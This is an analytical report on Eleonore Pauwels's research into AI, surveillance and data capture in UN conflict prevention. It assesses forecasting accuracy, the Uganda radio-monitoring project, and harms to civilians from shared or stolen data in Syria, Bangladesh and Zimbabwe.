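# AI, Data Capture and Conflict Prevention in the Work of Eleonore Pauwels and UNU-CPR

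## The research, its authors and the technologies it examines

Between 2018 and 2020 the researcher Eleonore Pauwels wrote a series of papers on what artificial intelligence (AI) and mass data collection mean for the United Nations' efforts to prevent violence. She argues that tools that help the UN anticipate violence can also expose civilians to surveillance, attack and manipulation, and that the UN should use them only under strict conditions. She began the series at the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), a think tank inside the UN, and continued it at the Global Center on Cooperative Security, a separate organisation in Washington that works on the causes of violent extremism. The best-known paper, a 2020 brief from the Global Center, covers data capture technologies, which are tools such as cameras, drones, phones and iris scanners that record people's bodies,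 movements, messages or behaviour.

### UNU-CPR and the UN's prevention work

UNU-CPR does policy research and training for the UN and its member states. It opened in 2014, has its headquarters in Manhattan near the UN Secretariat, and added a Geneva office in June 2022 with Swiss government support. Its academic independence comes from the charter that the UN General Assembly adopted for the United Nations University in 1973. The centre uses that freedom to criticise the UN system, which its *Strategic Priorities 2022-2026* (2024) describes as "inflexible to change, and often paralyzed by its own membership".

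The centre writes for the Secretariat (the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General), UN development bodies and member states. Much of its agenda follows requests from UN leaders and governments. Its role is advisory, and it cannot stop a UN agency from buying a surveillance tool.

In its current plan, UNU-CPR places most of its AI work outside its conflict prevention programme, under the heading "Anticipatory Action and Innovation". There it promises to advise the UN on AI, new data sources and predictive analytics, chiefly for humanitarian crises and climate change. Under conflict prevention, which includes research on mediation and peace operations, it credits better data sharing and analysis with "powerful insights". The institution thus leans towards more use of data. Pauwels's warnings are the work of one fellow there, not a statement of the institution's position.

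Conflict prevention at the UN includes several kinds of work. Early warning means detecting signs of coming violence in time for someone to act. Mediators help hostile parties negotiate. Peacekeepers, who may be soldiers, police or civilians, monitor ceasefires and protect people, and peacebuilders address the grievances and weak institutions that let violence return. All of them need to know what people in a conflict are doing and planning, and for a long time they learned this mainly from local contacts who trusted them.

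Machines supply a growing share of that knowledge. Pauwels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention*, describes mediation teams that follow troop positions and population movements on digital maps, and missions that fly unarmed drones over areas too large to patrol. UN Peacekeeping runs a platform, Unite Aware, on which peacekeepers log incidents and track patrols in real time. More data has not always led to better decisions. Parts of the prevention system already take in more information than their analysts can sift, and Pauwels expects this overload to push the UN towards automated analysis. An older problem underlies the overload. It is known as the warning-response gap, the failure to turn a warning of violence into action that prevents it.

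### The publications and their publishers

Pauwels came to the subject from science policy. The Global Center's *Eleonore Pauwels* profile lists a post at the European Commission and ten years at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington, where she led the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab. Her UNU-CPR fellowship, on "emerging cybertechnologies", covered 2018 and 2019, and anything she published after that belongs to other institutions.

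The series starts with an essay that the United Nations (2018) published on 21 December 2018 in its magazine, the *UN Chronicle*. Pauwels wrote that AI would be crucial to the UN's prevention work but was "as likely to disempower populations as it is to empower them". The essay also presented UNU-CPR's "AI and Global Governance" platform, which collected contributions from researchers, officials and companies.

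The main product of the fellowship was *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (Pauwels, 2019), a 76-page United Nations University report on how the UN could anticipate the dangers of AI as it combines with other technologies. It contains a survey of trends, a set of scenarios and principles for responsible use. Pauwels also proposes a "Global Foresight Observatory", in which a UN team would work through scenarios with governments, companies and other outside partners. The UN library dates the report 29 April 2019, while the United Nations University's page gives 3 January. Pauwels later cited it as 2 May 2019, which is closer to the library's date.

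Pauwels published two longer texts in 2020, after she had left UNU-CPR. *The Anatomy of Information Disorders in Africa* (Pauwels, 2020), published in July by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, studies elections in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. It examines information disorder, the spread of false, misleading or manipulated information, deliberate or not, on a scale that damages public debate. She wrote a follow-up for the same foundation, *Cyber-AI Convergence and Interference*, about attacks on the systems used to run elections. The Global Center's brief on data capture technologies is dated September 2020, though the Center's website says October. Norway's government funded the brief, and the views in it are the author's own.

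Pauwels also wrote a paper for the UN's peacekeepers, "Peacekeeping in an era of converging technologies and security threats". UN Peacekeeping lists it without a date, alongside three papers by other researchers. It is probably one of the five research papers that the UN commissioned for its digital strategy for peacekeeping, on which work began in November 2020. A footnote in a 2023 report by the International Peace Institute (IPI) dates one of the other three papers to 25 August 2021, so Pauwels's may well be from the same year.

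### Four families of tools

The 2020 brief is about behavioural monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on what individuals or groups do, say or feel in order to explain or predict their actions. Pauwels sorts the tools into four types by what the software extracts from a recording.

**Biometric and face recognition** identifies people by features unique to them, such as a fingerprint, an iris, a voice or the shape of an ear lobe. Related software estimates gender, race and age from appearance. An investigator could use these tools to work out which people in footage of an attack belong to an armed group. The software makes mistakes, and poor training data makes them worse for some populations than for others.

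**Action recognition** classifies what people in a video are doing, such as walking or fighting. Programmers can label in advance the behaviour that should trigger an alert, such as running, moving against traffic or carrying a gun. Alternatively, a deep learning system (software that finds patterns in very large sets of examples) can learn from past footage what is usual in a place and flag whatever departs from it. Pauwels reports in the Africa study that street cameras in Johannesburg work with a program called iSentry, which flags "abnormal behaviour". Unusual behaviour is a poor indicator of danger, because someone running away from an attack departs from the usual pattern as much as the attacker does.

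**Crowd analysis** tracks many people at once, mapping who seems to be with whom and flagging movements that are unusual for a crowd. It appeals to the UN because people often start to leave an area before an attack, and a system that detected the movement early would give some warning. Pauwels also sees uses in tracking epidemics, but a government could use the same software to monitor a protest.

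**Emotion recognition**, which the brief calls affect recognition, is meant to infer what people feel from their faces, voices, eye movements, pupils or gait. In her 2018 United Nations essay, Pauwels mentioned that it is used in the United States to look for signs of remorse in video testimony for the courts. In the 2020 brief, she says the technique "lacks scientific validity", citing the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Companies nevertheless apply it in recruitment, student evaluation and policing.

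That judgement is a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, since less than two years earlier Pauwels had written of algorithms that can "successfully analyse us". The brief is not quite consistent on the point. Pauwels's list of software and its possible uses in prevention includes satellite mapping and the detection of cyberattacks but not emotion recognition. Elsewhere, though, she includes emotion analysis among the techniques analysts could use to search news and social media for rising tension. Finding anger in a written post is a different task from recognising it in a face, but she does not draw the distinction. It matters for her argument because the kind of harm a tool does depends on whether it works. An accurate system gives its owner power over the people it monitors, while an inaccurate one can mark a frightened bystander as a threat.

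The UN could also adopt the uses that Pauwels matches with the software, but she does not show that it has adopted most of them. The projects she documents are tamer. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data analysis initiative, ran speech software over radio broadcasts in Uganda and obtained access to Twitter data. The World Food Programme hired the data company Palantir to improve food deliveries to people on a biometric register. Pauwels writes repeatedly of what the UN will be "tempted" to do next. Much of the brief is therefore a warning about what the UN might do, and the strength of that warning depends on how likely the UN is to do it.

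### AI convergence and dual use

AI convergence is Pauwels's term for AI combining with other technologies, such as biometrics, cyber tools and biotechnology, so that each extends what the others can do. She uses the example of Zimbabwe, where the government signed contracts in 2018 for camera networks with face recognition software. Somebody has to watch the video from an ordinary street camera, but this software can identify the people in it if it has access to a database of citizens' faces. Zimbabwe also requires people to register their SIM cards. Anyone who holds all of these records can link a person seen at a bus station to their phone and online activity, which none of the technologies would allow alone.

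In the *UN Chronicle* essay, "convergence" covers genomics, brain-computer interfaces, robotics and manufacturing. The 2019 report adds 3D printing. The 2020 brief deals mostly with AI and the sensors that feed it, and this narrower scope makes its claims easier to test. Companies own most of the data and employ most of the experts, so a UN agency that wants tools that combine these technologies has to get them from contractors, often through loosely regulated supply chains.

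Dual-use means usable both for a protective or civilian purpose and for a harmful one. The classic examples are physical goods, such as chemicals that go into both fertiliser and explosives, and states try to control who may buy them. Software and data are harder to control. Human rights investigators use a set of programs called VFRAME to search huge collections of war footage from Syria and Yemen for illegal munitions. Software that can detect a shell casing in a blurry frame could be trained to detect a face or a banner instead. Data can be dual-use even when the software is harmless. An aid agency can use a satellite map of a refugee settlement to decide where to send water, but an attacker could use the same map to locate the people living there.

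Pauwels concludes from this that the UN's good intentions do little to determine how its data is eventually used. Even if a mission collects data only to protect people, the data will still be useful to anyone who later steals, buys or demands it.

### How Pauwels works, and what her method can show

The brief is desk research. Pauwels collected cases that others had published, and did not run experiments, build a data set or test a forecasting system. Her 67 footnotes cite UN guides, academic articles, human rights investigations and a good deal of journalism. She also makes projections, many of which open with some version of "in the near future". The 2019 report also contains scenarios, in keeping with her recommendation that the UN use foresight, the structured use of scenarios to anticipate risks and misuse without assigning precise probabilities. Only the Africa study clearly goes beyond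 desk research, since Pauwels lists interviews and consultations with experts alongside its bibliography.

Collected cases are good evidence that something can happen. Pauwels reports that the Chinese government has trained face recognition to pick out Uighurs, an ethnic minority, and one such case is enough to show that automated ethnic profiling is possible. Cases can also show how a harm develops step by step, and so where someone might interrupt it.

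Pauwels picked cases in which something had gone wrong or plausibly could, and she has no count of the projects in which the UN collected data and nobody came to harm. Her papers therefore can't be used to calculate how often collection endangers people, or whether a good warning system would save more people than its leaks would kill. Many of the worst cases also involve governments or political consultancies, and drawing conclusions about the UN's conduct from theirs takes further argument. A plausible scenario about a stolen database helps a planner decide what to protect, but it does not show whether the chance of theft is one in ten or one in a thousand.

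Relying on second-hand evidence also introduces small errors. The brief dates a famine-monitoring project to 2019 and credits it to the World Food Programme, but the press release in its footnote is from September 2018, and Pauwels's *UN Chronicle* essay of that year named the World Bank as the builder. Her argument does not depend on these details, but the errors are a reason to check the original sources for details it does depend on.

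Her footnotes also point to rival positions. Allard Duursma and John Karlsrud, who write about "predictive peacekeeping", want UN missions to expand their use of prediction. Pauwels would let the UN use the tools only where it can first show that they comply with human rights. Mirca Madianou and Mark Latonero, who write about data collection in humanitarian aid, object to the collection itself. These writers disagree about whether prediction works well enough to be worth having, whether collecting the data endangers civilians, and whether any safeguard can hold once a government or an armed group wants what the UN has stored.

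## Can AI give useful warning of violence?

### The case for prediction

Staff in UN field missions log much of what happens around them in a database called SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise), including armed attacks, troop movements, abductions, hijackings, protests and signs of rising tension. Duursma and Karlsrud note in *Predict and prevent* (2020) that every section of a mission can consult it. The case for "predictive peacekeeping" starts from the fact that the UN already holds data it could use for forecasting. In *Predictive Peacekeeping* (2019), Duursma and Karlsrud expected the UN soon to rely on systematic analysis to find patterns in this information. If local violence follows patterns, a mission that spots them early could send a patrol before an attack. The two researchers see "great promise" here for machine learning, software that finds patterns in past examples,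 but warn in *Predict and prevent* that the data can fall into the wrong hands.

In a 2018 article in *Nature*, Weisi Guo, Kristian Gleditsch and Alan Wilson made a larger proposal, for an international consortium to build formal models of the steps by which societies go to war. According to the University of Warwick's press release, *Retool AI to forecast and limit wars* (2018), algorithms would look for spatial patterns in the competition between neighbouring groups and identify unstable boundaries. As part of the case for the system, the release puts its cost at tens of millions of dollars, compared with the $20 billion the UN spent on humanitarian aid in 2016 alone. On those figures, the system would pay for itself if it cut one such year's bill by half of one per cent, provided that somebody acted on the forecasts. But Gleditsch told the trade magazine behind Verdict's *How the UN could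 use AI to predict war* that current systems were "just not sophisticated enough".

Pauwels gives a more modest reason for the UN's interest in AI, which is data overload. This justifies automating the sorting of reports, which is easier than forecasting. A program that puts the ten most urgent incident reports at the top of an analyst's pile helps with the overload even if it makes no predictions.

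Pauwels foresees two uses that go well beyond sorting. The first, targeted behavioural monitoring, would track individuals and populations through phone metadata, financial transactions, location records and social media. Analysts might recognise an armed group by its distinctive pattern of activity. The second, automated situational analysis, would use software to search many streams of data for signs that a whole area was becoming dangerous. The difference matters for civilians because a forecast about a district need not name anyone in it.

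### How an anomaly becomes an alert

Both uses rely on anomaly detection, which has four steps. To illustrate them, suppose a mission counts the vehicles leaving a market town each day.

1. **Baseline.** The software works out what is usual. Over a year it finds an average of 200 vehicles a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far the daily count typically strays from the average) of 20.
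2. **Deviation.** One morning 290 vehicles leave. The count is 90 above the average, or 4.5 standard deviations.
3. **Alert.** The mission has told the software to flag anything more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means more than 260 vehicles. It sends an alert.
4. **Human judgement.** Somebody who knows the town decides whether families are fleeing an attack or driving to a festival.

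The software contributes only the number to the fourth step and has no information about why people left. The earlier steps can go wrong too. If the town has been at war for years, an exodus may look ordinary because the baseline already includes people fleeing, and normal trade after a ceasefire may look like an emergency.

### Listening to the radio in Uganda

UN Global Pulse tried automated listening on real radio broadcasts in Uganda. In the country's 2014 census, 55% of households named radio as their main source of information, and listeners phone in to talk shows about clinics, crime and refugees. *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) describes how Global Pulse's Kampala laboratory attached small computers to FM aerials in the capital and in Gulu, the largest town in the north. Software that the laboratory developed with Stellenbosch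 University in South Africa removed the music, turned speech in Luganda and Acholi into text, and searched the text for keywords. Analysts then listened to the matching clips, threw out the mistakes and translated the rest.

The software recognised about 50 words in every 100 in Luganda and 60 in Acholi. It could still detect discussion of a flood, because people use several words that suggest one and the software only had to catch some of them. Irrelevant matches were a bigger problem. By the time of the report, the analysts had reviewed 80,166 matches and found that about 96% were irrelevant. Nearly a quarter of all matches came from adverts, and others came from figures of speech such as "a flood of accusations". The analysts fully transcribed and categorised 873 clips, about 1% of what the software had sent them.

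Hidalgo-Sanchis (2018) reports in *Experimenting with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence to Support Peace and Security* that a search for refugees also returned conversations about athletes, because the Acholi expression for "refugee" literally means "runners of problems". Searches for hate speech have the same problem. *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* (2024) gives the example of "blood", which would match both a call to spill it and an appeal for donors. Software did much better with a fixed target. When the laboratory trained it to recognise a charity's campaign song, it found 23 of 34 broadcasts with no false alarms.

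The developers considered many false positives tolerable because human analysts discard them, according to *Fast ASR-free and almost zero-resource keyword spotting using DTW and CNNs* (2018), which describes a later version of the system. Stellenbosch University's *Low resource radio browsing for agile developmental and humanitarian monitoring in Uganda* also rates the performance as sufficient for real use by UN relief managers. It probably was sufficient as a filter, since a small team could not have listened to hundreds of hours of radio a day.

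There is much less evidence that it works as a warning system. Its best result concerns disease. In August 2016 the laboratory found talk of cholera in northern refugee settlements two days before the government announced the outbreak. Two days can matter a good deal with cholera, but this is a single case. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis do not report that anyone acted on the rumours, nor do they count the rumours that proved false. A similar study of malaria was mostly inconclusive because the filters found few discussions of it.

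The recordings show people's worries about conflict. Ugandans were largely welcoming when refugees began arriving from South Sudan in 2016, but by late 2017 Hidalgo-Sanchis could quote a community leader who linked refugees to a rise in murders, and presenters who feared that refugees would bring guns. One official described on air how men had secretly recruited local youths for a rebellion in South Sudan, but the authorities had already arrested one of the recruiters. Hidalgo-Sanchis did not compare the clips with later attacks, so the project could not show whether such talk comes before violence.

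Pauwels overstated the project's findings when she wrote that it had shown that radio analysis could provide "early warning of an impending crisis". Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis said only that such data could be combined with other sources to feed early warning systems. They also acknowledged that men call in far more than women, that the poorest cannot always afford the call, and that fear of retribution keeps some subjects off the air. An armed group that frightens people into silence would be hard to detect this way.

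### Rare events, false alarms and trust in machines

Data from places at risk of war is generally scarce and skewed. Global Pulse analysed 2,500 public Facebook groups in Somalia, where about 8% of the population used Facebook, and expected most of those users to be young men in towns. In a year of posts, the terms most associated with the Somali word for war included "courage" and "opposition", but also "shed" and "book". Pauwels lists poor data, noise and the difficulty of simulating human decisions among the reasons that predictions may fail. For this list, she cites the *Nature* article by Guo, Gleditsch and Wilson, so advocates and critics of prediction agree on many of the problems but disagree about whether more investment would solve them.

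Pauwels quotes an objection from Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has written on predictive policing, that such systems assume the world divides clearly into threats and non-threats. A militia that protects a village one month and robs it the next fits neither label. Pauwels adds that once analysts define a threat as a pattern of behaviour, they need more monitoring to detect it. A model can partly avoid Asaro's problem by giving a district a 14% risk of violence without calling it a threat. The division into two classes then appears only when an official decides which level of risk deserves an alert. Asaro's objection is stronger against the monitoring of individuals, where a label can lead to an arrest or a drone strike.

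Even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 district-months (each one district observed for one month), violence breaks out in 100. A model that catches 80% of the outbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 calm months gives 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. About 14% of its 575 alarms are correct.

Whether it is enough for 14% of alarms to be right depends on what the UN would do with them. A district picked at random has a 1% chance of an outbreak, so an alarm multiplies the estimated risk by 14. That easily justifies a phone call to a local contact, but it would be a poor basis for moving a battalion, since six out of seven moves would be to the wrong place. Catching more outbreaks would hardly help. A model that caught all 100, with the same 5% error on calm months, would still be right in only 17% of its alarms.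 Cutting the error on calm months from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms from 14% to 45%.

Human review is the usual remedy, but reviewers, especially overworked ones, may stop questioning a machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias. The Kampala analysts were fairly safe from it because nobody trusts a filter that is wrong 96% of the time, though staff using such a filter may ignore the alarm that matters. Automation bias is a greater danger with a system that is right nine times out of ten, because after months of good advice a reviewer may accept a wrong result without checking it. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard unless the reviewer has the time and local knowledge to disagree.

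### Known hot spots and new outbreaks

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019) is the most informative test of conflict forecasting among the studies here, though it is now several years old. A journal published it later with the same six authors in a different order (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022). The researchers chose Colombia and Indonesia because both had long histories of violence and unusually good local data. If prediction failed there, it would be hard to expect much of it in a country with worse records.

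For Indonesia, the researchers used reports of violence from 120 local newspapers between 1998 and 2014. For Colombia, they used records of armed clashes and attacks from 1988 to 2005, drawn from 25 newspapers and a network of Catholic priests who reported from remote areas. They added hundreds of possible predictors, such as terrain, ethnic mix, crop prices, rainfall and election results. They then trained four kinds of algorithm on past years, used each to forecast the following year, and combined the four forecasts.

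The main score is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen place that had violence than to a randomly chosen place that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table compares the full model with one that used only traits that do not change in the data, such as mountains or religious make-up.

| What the model forecast for the next year | Indonesia, all predictors | Indonesia, fixed traits only | Colombia, all predictors | Colombia, fixed traits only |
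|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one violent event | 0.814 | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.830 |
| Hot spot (five or more events) | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.875 |
| Sharp rise on the previous year | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.768 |

The models' scores are excellent for hot spots and look respectable for sharp rises, but Blattman and colleagues conclude that the models "poorly predict new outbreaks or escalations". The columns for fixed traits show why. Traits such as mountainous terrain do not change from year to year, so they cannot predict whether next year will be worse than this one, yet in Indonesia a model with only fixed traits did as well as the full model. The models had learned which places are prone to sudden rises, but little about when the rises come. They did especially badly at forecasting how far a place would depart from its own average. Adding commodity prices, natural disasters and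 weather seldom helped.

A government deciding where to station police for several years could use such a model. A peacekeeping commander probably knows the hot spots already and wants to know which quiet area will turn violent next month, but annual forecasts do not predict violence month by month.

The results also bear on Pauwels's worry about surveillance. The forecasts that worked used terrain, census data and newspaper reports, which don't require cameras or phone records. The forecasts of timing failed, and Blattman and colleagues suggest using phone metadata and social media to improve them. The UN would then be collecting the most sensitive kinds of data with little evidence that they help.

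They offer several explanations for the failure. Some outbreaks may be close to random. Grievances and the loss of trust between neighbours are hard to measure. Armed groups also react to their opponents, and may attack a place because nobody expects it. Gleditsch (2022) has since suggested that forecasters could do better by studying how leaders make the decisions these outcomes depend on. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* is more hopeful. It notes that Syria's civil war grew out of protests over the torture of boys who had painted graffiti on a school wall, and argues that even outbreaks that look random may be foreseeable with more data and better algorithms.

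These findings do not limit what systems in 2026 can do. The Indonesian data end in 2014, and the algorithms are older than today's large language models, which are far better at telling a blood drive from a threat and should remove many of the false matches that wasted the Kampala analysts' time. Forecasting when violence will start is a different problem, which better reading of text can solve only if people say or write something revealing beforehand. For newer systems, such as the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), whose 2016 prototype Blattman and colleagues outscored, scores for previously calm places are therefore the ones to look for, because a high average score can come entirely from countries already at war.

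### From warning to action

Even an accurate forecast can fail to prompt action, a problem known as the warning-response gap. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant's report of hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsis. As he recounts in his memoir *Shake Hands with the Devil*, headquarters forbade him to raid the weapons stores. The genocide began that April, three months after the UN received this specific warning. An algorithm would not obviously have changed the decision.

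The UN has found a way to shorten the delay for other kinds of disaster. Its humanitarian office, OCHA, agrees in advance on a forecast threshold that releases money before the shock arrives, so officials don't have to debate whether to act once the warning comes. But OCHA (2022) had confined these pilots to climate events and disease outbreaks. When its leadership asked whether the same could work for conflict, a review of the research found that prediction was still "complex and hard". False alarms add a further difficulty, because a threshold that releases money automatically will also release it for every false positive. Responding automatically to false alarms may be tolerable for food or mediation funds, but it would not be for troops.

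Work on tools for peacekeepers has continued. GESDA's *Radar Spotlight* reports that in July 2023 the Swiss ambassador told the Security Council about a prototype that the Swiss university ETH and the UN Operations and Crisis Centre were developing, partly to protect civilians. It also cites a paper on predictive technologies that Eduardo Albrecht wrote for UNU-CPR. Even if the prototype works, it may not lead missions to act sooner. Neither the Kampala team nor Blattman and colleagues measured whether such tools lead to earlier action.

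The usefulness of a warning is hard to measure, because a warning that works can look like a mistake. If a model predicts an attack and the attackers stay away because a patrol arrives, the forecast counts as a false positive. Blattman and colleagues likewise note that a region may be peaceful because the government expected trouble and sent forces there. A mission could address this problem by giving forecasts to commanders in some randomly chosen districts but not others, then comparing how soon patrols went out and how many people died. Withholding a warning that might save lives would be hard to defend if the model were known to work, but a trial is much easier to justify when accuracy is 14% and there are too few patrols to answer every alarm.

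## How data collection and disinformation can harm civilians

To warn of violence, the UN has to gather information about the people it wants to protect. In her 2020 brief, Pauwels describes two ways this information can hurt them. The first is exposure, where somebody else uses data that an agency collected for people's protection to find, profile or punish them. The second is manipulation, where somebody uses their knowledge of what a group fears to turn it against its neighbours.

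Pauwels worries most that local informants will be exposed. A villager who tells a mission where an armed group is camping leaves a trace even if nobody reads the message, because the network records which phone contacted which, when and from where. An armed group with access to those records could work out who talked. Civilians come to harm this way only if a hostile party obtains the data, links it to a person or place, and acts on it. None of the brief's main cases clearly shows all three steps.

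### Hospitals on a shared list

The most serious case comes from northwest Syria. Under a scheme called deconfliction, which did not involve AI, aid organisations could give OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, the coordinates of their clinics and schools. OCHA emailed these to the warring parties so that they would not bomb the sites by mistake. Pauwels reports that in 2019 six attacks hit sites or aid movements whose details the UN had shared this way.

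Pauwels's source is a briefing to the Security Council by Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, who said that deconfliction was "not proving effective" as protection. She cites the attacks as a sign of "data misuse", which is a more serious charge because it implies that somebody used the list to choose targets.

A UN Board of Inquiry later examined a group of attacks, which may not be the same six. According to UN News (2020), the Syrian government did not respond to requests to visit the sites, so the Board relied on witnesses, satellite images and other records. The Board set aside one of its seven incidents because the hospital was neither on the list nor supported by the UN. *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* (Hamza), a teaching case on the laws of war, reprints the Board's account of four others.

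| Site | Who received the coordinates | Date of attack | Likely attacker, according to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya clinic | Russia, January 2019 | 3 May 2019 | Syrian government ("highly probable") |
| Kafr Nabutha clinic | Russia, March 2018 | 7 May 2019 | Syrian government and its allies ("plausible") |
| Nayrab refugee camp | US-led coalition and Turkey, April 2018 | 14 May 2019 | Opposition groups or the extremist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham ("probable") |
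| Ariha child protection centre | Russia, September 2018 | 28 July 2019 | Syrian government and/or its allies ("highly probable") |

The list probably had nothing to do with the attack on the camp, which killed 11 people, because the Board found no sign that the opposition groups had received it. Russia had the exact coordinates of the other three sites, and OCHA expected it to pass them to the Syrian government, but the Board could not establish whether it did. The attacks came between four and fourteen months after the emails. The government's offensive in the spring of 2019 explains the timing of the two May attacks at least as well as the list does.

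The attack on Ariha looks deliberate because one bomb fell about 50 metres from the centre on a Saturday and another landed two or three metres from its front the next day. But the centre is in the middle of a town, so an air force could have found it without the UN's help.

Two advocacy groups responded to the inquiry but disagreed about whether the UN was to blame. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* accuses the UN of giving targeting information to the bombers. It cites a doctor in besieged Aleppo who refused to share his hospital's location and believes this is why the hospital survived. In the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem* (2020), Jahaan Pittalwala blames the governments that dropped the bombs and objects to shifting responsibility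 onto OCHA.

These positions are closer than they sound, since both groups say that deconfliction works only if the warring parties want to spare hospitals. The Syrian government signaled that it did not when it told the UN in July 2019 that terrorists had overrun every health facility in Idlib and that none still counted as a hospital. A list could not protect a clinic from a government that held this view. Determining whether the list made things worse would require comparing attacks on listed clinics with attacks on similar unlisted ones, since one surviving hospital in Aleppo is too little evidence.

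### Refugees' records

Pauwels's case from Greece rests on much less evidence, a single sentence she quotes from a 2019 *New York Times* opinion article by Latonero. Officials giving medical aid to Syrian refugees feared that the Syrian military would steal their records, so they treated patients without taking any personal data. This shows that people close to the problem took the threat seriously and that some care is possible without a database, but not that Syria tried to steal anything. Without records, however, a doctor can't easily follow up a diabetic or a child halfway through a course of vaccines.

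Better evidence has appeared since the brief, from a case in which data that a UN agency helped to collect reached the government that refugees had fled. More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, have crossed from Myanmar into Bangladesh since 2016 to escape crimes against humanity. In June 2018 UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, began registering them jointly with the Bangladeshi government, taking fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food and health care. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to readmit. UNHCR confirmed that the lists from 2019 onwards drew on the joint registration.

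Human Rights Watch and UNHCR disagree about whether refugees consented to having their data shared with Myanmar. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had believed the registration was only for counting people and giving them aid. One of them later noticed that his receipt, printed only in English, had a "yes" beside the question about sharing his data with Myanmar, though he said nobody had asked him. UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff asked every family separately about Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice, and gave the same aid to those who refused.

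Twenty-four interviews cannot establish what happened to several hundred thousand people. But UNHCR conceded to Human Rights Watch that fuller explanations might have helped in some cases, and it had not carried out the full data protection assessment its own policy requires.

The harm so far has been less than the refugees feared. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return, including 21 of the interviewees, who hid in other camps to avoid being forced back. By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone to return, and UNHCR said it had found no harm to refugees or their families through its monitoring. But Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and UNHCR cannot make it give the data back.

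Hackers can also steal data that an agency has not shared. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announced that hackers had broken into servers holding records of more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and families separated by war. The hackers had exploited an unpatched flaw and went unnoticed for 70 days. The ICRC had to take its tracing systems offline, which delayed its work reuniting families. It reported no evidence that anyone had published or sold the records. That is only mildly reassuring, because someone using them to find a detainee's relatives would have no reason to publish them.

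### People who cannot refuse

Madianou and Latonero go further than Pauwels, arguing that collecting data from people who cannot refuse is itself a harm, even if nobody later steals or misuses it. Madianou argued in *The Biometric Assemblage* (2019) that biometric registration lets governments monitor refugees and lets companies test their products, while refugees bear the risk. Latonero wrote his article during a dispute in Yemen, where the World Food Programme had suspended some of its food aid while it pressed the Houthi authorities to accept biometric registration. People who would go hungry without aid have little real choice about giving their data.

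One of the 24 Rohingya interviewees described this. He was the only one who remembered UNHCR asking whether it could share his data with Myanmar, and he agreed because he needed the card and thought he would not get it if he refused. If UNHCR's account is right, he could have refused and still received the card. For Madianou and Latonero that hardly matters, because a person who depends on an agency for food has good reason not to test its rules.

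Defenders of data collection usually reply that aid requires records. UNHCR uses registration to identify people with particular needs and to reunite families, and the Smart Card gave the Rohingya valid identification with a written commitment against forced return. The ICRC could not trace a missing person without a name. This is a good reason to collect names and family details but a weaker reason to collect iris scans. Human Rights Watch accepts that Bangladesh needed some personal data but doubts that the biometrics were necessary. The objection is therefore strongest against collecting data that the aid does not require. Better security would not answer the objection, because encryption might have stopped a thief but would not have given the man with the Smart Card a real choice.

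### Zimbabwe's cameras and voter lists

In 2020 Pauwels wrote, prematurely, that the Chinese company CloudWalk "is deploying" face recognition in Zimbabwe to build a database of citizens. According to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, the company was still waiting in May 2018 for the government's database and for the cameras and network. Research ICT Africa's *Zimbabwe’s Vision 2030 clouds Big Brother technology* (2021) says only that the project "was to include" a national facial database. A year later, despite its headline, Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* described the company as moving "step by slow step" towards a database of registered voters.

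There are signs that the government did not drop the plan. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that the government spent $20 million in 2020 on the first phase of a $100 million surveillance contract with the Chinese company Huawei that also involves CloudWalk. *Biometrics and Digital Identity in Zimbabwe* (Hove, 2023) reviews the country's biometric systems, but the only face recognition it lists under surveillance is equipment that Japan donated to the police. The contracts exist, but none of these sources documents a working national network by mid-2023. The government could have built more in secret.

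Hove gives a better-documented example of misuse, which did not involve cameras. Before the 2018 election, Zimbabwe registered voters with fingerprints and photographs, using equipment that the UN Development Programme was originally going to finance. Shortly before the vote, people who had recently registered received text messages that addressed them by name, identified their constituency and asked them to vote for the ruling party's candidates. Hove says that the electoral commission had shared voters' details with the party. Although this misuse led to unwanted text messages rather than arrests, a message showing that the ruling party knows a voter's name and constituency may still frighten people in a country with a history of election violence.

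### Forged videos and emotional targeting

Those messages were a crude version of what Pauwels calls emotional manipulation. She fears that a political party or armed group could analyse what people post, read and share, work out which fears move each community, and send it material that plays on those fears. This does not require software that claims to read emotions from faces. Conflict analysis could help the manipulators, because a study of why two communities distrust each other can also be used to set them against each other. A faction would learn little from the UN's analysis of radio phone-ins, which it can listen to itself, but could learn a great deal from private messages or interviews.

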